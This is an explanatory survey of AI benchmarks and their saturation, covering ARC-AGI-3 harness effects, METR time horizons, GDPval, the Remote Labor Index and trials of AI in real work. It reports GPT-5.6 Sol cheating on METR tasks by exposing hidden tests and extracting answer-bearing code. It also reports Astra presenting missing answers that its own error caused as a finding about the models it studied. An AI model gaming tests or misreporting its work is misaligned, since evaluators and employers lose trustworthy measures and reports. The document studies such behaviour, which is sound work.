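When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best public AI systems scored below 10%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 95.0%, and ARC Prize itself reported 90.4% for Opus 5. By either figure, this second test remained hard for AI for about as long as it takes to develop two or three generations of models.

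The third lasted about five months. The initial scores depend slightly on the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, when models were compared with the second-best of ten human players. The 0.50% comes from an April revision that compared them with the middle player instead, which is a lower standard. No model scored above 1% under either set of rules. In mid-2026, the writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored nearly 20 times as much as the model OpenAI had released three months earlier, and that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra reached 99.9% in early September.

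ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. With OpenAI's context management, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human figure on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize now describes the behaviour of frontier models as close to binary, in that once a model grasps how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had told Fast Company in advance that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI.

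### Why two harnesses gave 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI found the cause of the difference in July, while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness kept Sol's past moves and its brief notes on them but deleted its private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old material to make room instead of dropping it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

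ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. More reasoning generally helped Astra in the standard harness, where it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 62.7% at the maximum setting. More reasoning made almost no difference in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so some of the gain probably came from a better record of the game.

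In his reply to OpenAI's July result, Chollet draws a reasonable line between fair and unfair help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. An experiment by ARC Prize shows why scores from benchmark-specific harnesses mislead. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

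Preserving reasoning and compacting old text are general settings, so the 99.9% score is legitimate under Chollet's rule. It is also the fairer score to compare with people's, because people remember their plans between key presses. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two kinds of score and exaggerates the advance.

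### Did the developers train for the games?

A high score means less if developers achieved it by training the model on large numbers of similar puzzles, a problem Chollet described in 2019. They probably did so, at least in part, on the two older tests. ARC stores colours as numbers, and when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can also make such material in bulk. A model invents and solves puzzles in the same style, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones.

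Cognizant's experiment gives an idea of how far such specialisation can go. Its researchers trained a tiny model, with 75 million adjustable numbers, from scratch on only ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after little more than four hours on a single chip. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 17%.

ARC-AGI-3 protects its test mainly by keeping most of its games secret. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and they are easier than the rest and have little in common with them. ARC Prize refuses to rank anyone on the public games, and released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also reports results on the public games separately from those on the hidden competition set, where programs run offline on one chip for nine hours. Commercial models are tested on another 55 "semi-private"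 games, which pass through the developer's servers, leaving a small risk of a leak. When it announced a verification programme, ARC Prize also named five AI laboratories as sponsors and set up an academic panel to audit its testing.

Keeping a test's games hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The best evidence on this concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning ran it on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.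 Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

Both explanations can be partly right. Practice on similar games would teach a model to look for keys, counters and doors, much as an experienced player does. It wouldn't teach the rules of a particular hidden game, and Astra worked those out in nearly every case, usually in fewer moves than people. Aguilera Briones worries more broadly that a definition tied to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. AI systems have beaten three ARC tests in turn, but the worry remains because each test involved small coloured grids.

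ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A new job in a hospital or a shop has none of these features. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that the foundation was already working on a fourth version when it released the third, and planned a fifth. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself. The current test has little left to measure when models use their own context management. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of AI ability, but a newer model can beat Astra's 99.9%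 on the ARC test by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Words heard and words read

The move count in ARC-AGI-3 includes only moves made during the game. The denominator in Chollet's formula for intelligence also includes the knowledge and experience a player had beforehand, in which people and models differ enormously.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, takes 100 million words as a generous estimate of the language a child has met by the age of 13. Companies rarely say how much text they use for their best models, but Meta stated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained those models on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words:

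$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times0.75}{100\times10^{6}}\approx 110{,}000$$

A child would need nearly one and a half million years to hear that much. An adult who reads constantly might have heard or read several times as many words as the 13-year-old, but the ratio would still be in the tens of thousands.

The ratio overstates the gap in some respects. Llama 3 learned law, chemistry, programming and many languages, which no 13-year-old has done. Children also learn from what they see and touch and from the answers they get when they speak. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text. But children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be essential to that skill.

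The BabyLM challenge makes a fairer comparison by limiting models to roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter division, and the organisers test them on grammar and language understanding. In a typical grammar question, the model has to assign a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps". Warstadt and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first mostly failed, while better network design helped a great deal.

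A model can learn much of the grammar of English from roughly as many words as a child hears. The winners of the BabyLM challenge did this partly by training on the same text many times, which a child can't do with speech, and for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found that entries which used more computation tended to do better. None of this shows that 100 million words could produce anything like Astra. Every sentence contains grammar, but a fact about kidney disease may appear only once in a million pages, and a model can't learn it unless that page is in its training text.

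This makes Astra's result on the games harder to interpret. Astra learned each game from less experience than people needed, after training on vastly more experience than any person has. By Chollet's full definition, it could still be a less efficient learner than the people it beat. But how quickly the model learns the next task and whether it retains what it learned matter more to someone who wants to use it, because the developer has already done the training.

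### Learning that lasts

A model can hold new experience in its context window, in stored notes or in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The context window works well, but only temporarily. In a game of ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned the rules within the window, but its weights were unchanged when the game ended. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues could give GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories despite its skill within a session.

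Notes last longer, but the model has to decide what to write, find it again at the right moment and reread it every time. A new tax inspector can carry a manual of warning signs, but an inspector who has checked ten thousand returns notices that something is wrong before she can say what, and she couldn't have written down everything she had learned. Astra's scores give a rough measure of what is lost by relying on notes. At maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own visible notes and 98.6% when the software preserved its working state. The gap was this large even though a game is short compared with most jobs.

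Good notes can still help a great deal. Ashpreet Bedi of Agno, a company that sells software for building AI agents, had GPT-5.6 write manuals as it played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Bedi reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026) that a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 after reading the manuals. Without them, it scored 37.33 and used three times as much text. The manuals described the same games the smaller model then played, so the result reflects its ability to use instructions more than its ability to learn an unfamiliar game. Notes can also mislead a model if it records a wrong guess and later trusts it. To address this, Karten's system in *Continual Harness* rates every entry from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule that experience has repeatedly confirmed. It revises its notes after each completed level and each defeat.

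Changing a model's weights is closer to how people learn, but the main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store everything the model knows, so adjusting them to fit new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. Developers normally avoid this by mixing old and new material in a large training run, which is too slow and expensive to repeat whenever a user corrects the model.

Several experiments in 2025 reduced the damage. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study material about it, and train on that material. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. It got 47.0% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, which was barely better than no training. However, its answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on new ones.

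In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested a way to reduce this forgetting. Their model contains a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any piece of text. When it learns a new fact, the method changes only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Learning a set of new facts by ordinary retraining lowered the model's score on an older set of general-knowledge questions by 89%. A common method that trains only a small add-on to the weights lowered the score by 71%. Lin and colleagues' method lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

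*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), extended this kind of work from facts to skills. The researchers let a model answer with a worked example in its context window, then trained the same model to answer that way without the example. This training stored in the model's weights an ability that had depended on the example. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. The models were much smaller than Astra, and a handful of skills in a laboratory is far less than an employee learns in a year. An 11% loss from one batch of facts would also be serious if it recurred with every batch, since ten in a row would leave about 31% of the original score.

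## Tests of expert problems and long tasks

Playing an ARC game well takes almost no knowledge, so a high score is little evidence that AI can do work that takes people years of study. Other benchmarks consist of problems that only specialists can solve. On the hardest of these in mathematics, AI went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them in fourteen months.

The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are close to research level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.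 Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

Progress has been slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from across the academic disciplines. Its makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low initial scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. One likely reason progress has been slower is that many of the questions depend on obscure facts. Even a model that can work out a proof it has never seen can't translate an inscription in a script it never learned.

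### What a saturated benchmark leaves unknown

Saturation of a benchmark shows that models can do nearly all of its tasks, but not how far beyond those tasks they could go or whether they can do tasks it leaves out. A Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet according to Stanford HAI, the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, while people got 90.1%.

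A high score can also come from contamination, meaning the training data included the test questions. Epoch's secrecy protects FrontierMath from accidental leaks, but OpenAI paid for much of the collection and can see many of the problems. The best evidence against memorisation therefore comes from problems with no known answer, because there is no answer to leak. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude would be such evidence if it holds up.

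SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real software, has both leaked problems and faulty tests. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that some of the problems had appeared in the training data of frontier models. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about one in six problems on the whole benchmark. A model can pass one of these faulty problems only if it happens to write the solution the tests accept or has memorized it. The last few points at the top of the scale may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

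Stanford HAI cites a review of nine other benchmarks and gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the axis on its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 most suspicious questions, so the rate across a whole benchmark could be much lower. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some right answers may have counted as wrong in 2025, so the 5% and the 97.6% are not strictly comparable, but the rise is too large for errors to explain most of it.

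The dependence on answers that a program can check matters more for the size of the gap. Developers use such checks in training too, so any task that suits a benchmark also suits training. METR (2026) points out that, to avoid overstating the models' abilities, a benchmark designer would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI laboratories use themselves, which is hard. Much expert work has no answer key. A mathematician has to decide which problem to spend the next two years on, and a consultant may have to tell a client that the whole plan is a mistake.

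### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to tell from an exam score what a model can do outside the exam. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR therefore proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR starts with self-contained tasks that have clear criteria for success, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its January 2026 suite has 228 of them, ranging from about a second of work to more than 20 hours. One of the longer tasks is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled part of it.

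METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long, while an ordinary average would give five. When a task has no reliable human time, a researcher usually estimates its length.

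Next, each model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that the model got by cheating and normally count them as failures. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the estimated chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

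When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a long task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

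### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
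| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond reliable range |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's (2026) January table. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, a penalty on steep curves that had made every model's curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, and Lee (2026) reports its very wide interval in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

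In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. A later chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives about 188 days from 2019 and 129 days from 2023. The choice of period greatly affects forecasts, because another year of growth would multiply the horizon by 3.6 at METR's slowest rate and by 17 at its fastest.

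Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the range from two to 30 minutes between GPT-4o in 2024, at about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That could explain part of the 89-day doubling time, which is calculated from 2024 onward.

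The highest horizons in the series are also based on very few tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR found that such estimates are often off by a factor of three or four, and that the longest ones are probably too high on average. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the adjustment.

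A few tasks can change the result substantially. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. Excluding the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those problems.

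METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Mythos is therefore a lower bound, and nobody can calculate a recent growth rate from it.

### Success half the time

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its old suite. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. In minutes, $h$ is 289, and success is 80% when $t$ is 27, so

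$$\left(\frac{27}{289}\right)^{\beta}=\frac14,\qquad \beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx 0.58$$

With $\beta$ known, the formula gives the task length for any success rate.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 28% | 24 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it would still complete more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person 24 hours. For the same reason, a user who wants fewer failures has to give it far shorter tasks.

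The last row extrapolates beyond the data and only illustrates how demanding high reliability is. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, which is more than its whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

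The two inputs are also uncertain. METR's interval for the 50% figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the method's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Both figures predate METR's March correction, which removed a penalty that had tended to lower 80% horizons.

The curve also reacts strongly to failures on very easy tasks. METR showed this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one.

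An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. A model with a 50% success rate could pass every task half the time, or always pass half of the tasks and never pass the others. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

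Repeated attempts help only on tasks where an AI system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If each attempt is independent and has a 50% chance of success, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Someone must still be able to identify the successful attempt before acting on it. Good tests make that possible for code, but once an email has been sent or a weapon fired, it is too late to choose a different attempt.

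Errors also accumulate over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete 20 steps without an error only about 67% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation understates how often they succeed. Still, Stanford HAI found that the agents of early 2026 failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. METR notes that some tasks are not worth automating unless the success rate exceeds 98%.

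### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol exposed the hidden tests by putting code into its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

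Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

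METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The lowest is closest to what an employer would get, since copying the answers to a test does not fix real software. It could still understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

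### From software to other work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. That inference holds only if AI's time horizons on software tasks carry over to other work, and METR's own results give several reasons to doubt that they do.

Horizons differ widely between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. The computer-use figure is probably out of date. Stanford HAI reports that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. A large gap between two fields at one date is therefore weak evidence that the gap will last.

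Even within software, models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's suite. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than relying only on automatic tests. METR's tasks need no knowledge of a particular company, customer or body of code. A two-hour task is one that a newly hired programmer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although higher-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR has no explanation for this.

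OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence from real research tasks. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Months earlier, a model had reached a benchmark horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in actual research. He seems right about current ability, though part of the difference may arise because researchers who know a project need fewer hours for the same task. Progress on the real tasks was also rapid, with the success rate doubling from 23% in March.

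METR has tried to replace the pass mark with a comparison of costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI buy the same amount of improvement. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The AI models were better value only for budgets up to about $3,300. The estimate of human spending is very uncertain, and both models have successors, but the measure can show small improvements that an ordinary benchmark would count as failures.

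*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. How much this counts against the models depends on how many proposals by people the same staff would have accepted. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

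## Trials of AI in real work

Most of METR's tasks come with an automatic check, but few paid jobs do. Several groups have therefore asked people to judge how well AI agents do work that clients or employers had already paid people to do. Two of these tests included GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its work matched or beat a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons in one test, and it completed 2.5% of the projects in the other to a standard a client would accept.

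### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The higher score comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Each task consists of a request and reference files. One, for example, asks for a reply to a dissatisfied customer. An expert compares the AI's finished work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

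At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and GPT-5 second, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, but neither quite matched the professionals. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines GPT-5.2's December score of 70.9%. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model scores about 74%.

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with newer models, but it ranks them against each other. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected share of wins of

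$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full, and should win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The leading models are therefore nearly level, but these ratings don't measure how any of them compares with a professional.

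The lower score comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and the files the freelancer started from. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, with a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. Graders compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

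Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three graders vote on each project and that graders agree 94.4% of the time. This agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds because almost every project fails, and two graders who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rise to 16.1%, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes to Claude Fable 5. The leaderboard now lists Fable 5 at 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects), Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With so few projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%. The July leaderboard predates Astra and Fable 5.1, so the best current agent's rate is probably higher.

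Some of the increase came from better equipment. At launch, each agent could spend $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new setup in which an agent gets up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises its work as a demanding client would. The budget is now $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose text costs more to generate. If Fable 5 spent its full budget on every project, each success would cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers' versions. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under the cap, but the client would still have to find the one deliverable in six that is good enough.

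Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with human graders on the overall success rate of older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human graders did. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge can only notice this by opening the model in the right program and inspecting it from different angles, which is the kind of computer use AI agents are still worst at.

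### Why the estimates differ

Task length does not seem to explain the gap between 70.9% and 2.5%, even though the freelance projects take people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier benchmarks. Within the index, the models' success rate is flat or rises slightly with the time a person needed. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they do not fit this work. Transcribing music takes a professional little time, but the models still fail at it, while they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

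The kind of work probably matters more. The index has many projects in 3D modeling, architecture, animation and sound, and a smaller share in writing, research and software than earlier tests had. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the early agents' failures involved amateurish quality, 35.7% incomplete work and 17.6% corrupt or unusable files, with some projects failing in several ways. In a failed project, a house might change shape from one view to the next. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data.

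The pass marks also differ. In GDPval, the AI passes if an expert judges its document at least as good as the professional's, so a flawed report can pass if the professional's was worse. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. But because it compares the AI with one particular freelancer, another competent freelancer might not score 100%. A score of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that AI is 15.8% of the way to human level.

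Both tests give the AI most of the context it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when the request contained more context, and the freelancers who wrote up their projects for the index already knew what information the job had needed. The index also excludes work that involves talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise as AI becomes more useful, but argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

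*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs. The models had to find the context themselves for tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a text limit that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

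| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | One professional deliverable | A complete freelance project | Regular tasks of Epoch's staff |
| Context | Request and reference files | Client's brief and input files | The AI has to gather it |
| Standard | As good as a professional's version | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Everything Epoch would require of an employee |
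| Result | GPT-5.2: 70.9% | GPT-5.2: 2.5%; Fable 5: 15.8% | Fable 5.1 and Astra: 65% of requirements, no finished task |

AI finished none of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch chose them. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing. The results are still informative because newer models have not passed the remaining tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard.

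### A shop and a village

Project Vend tested an AI on a whole job, though a small one. In spring 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

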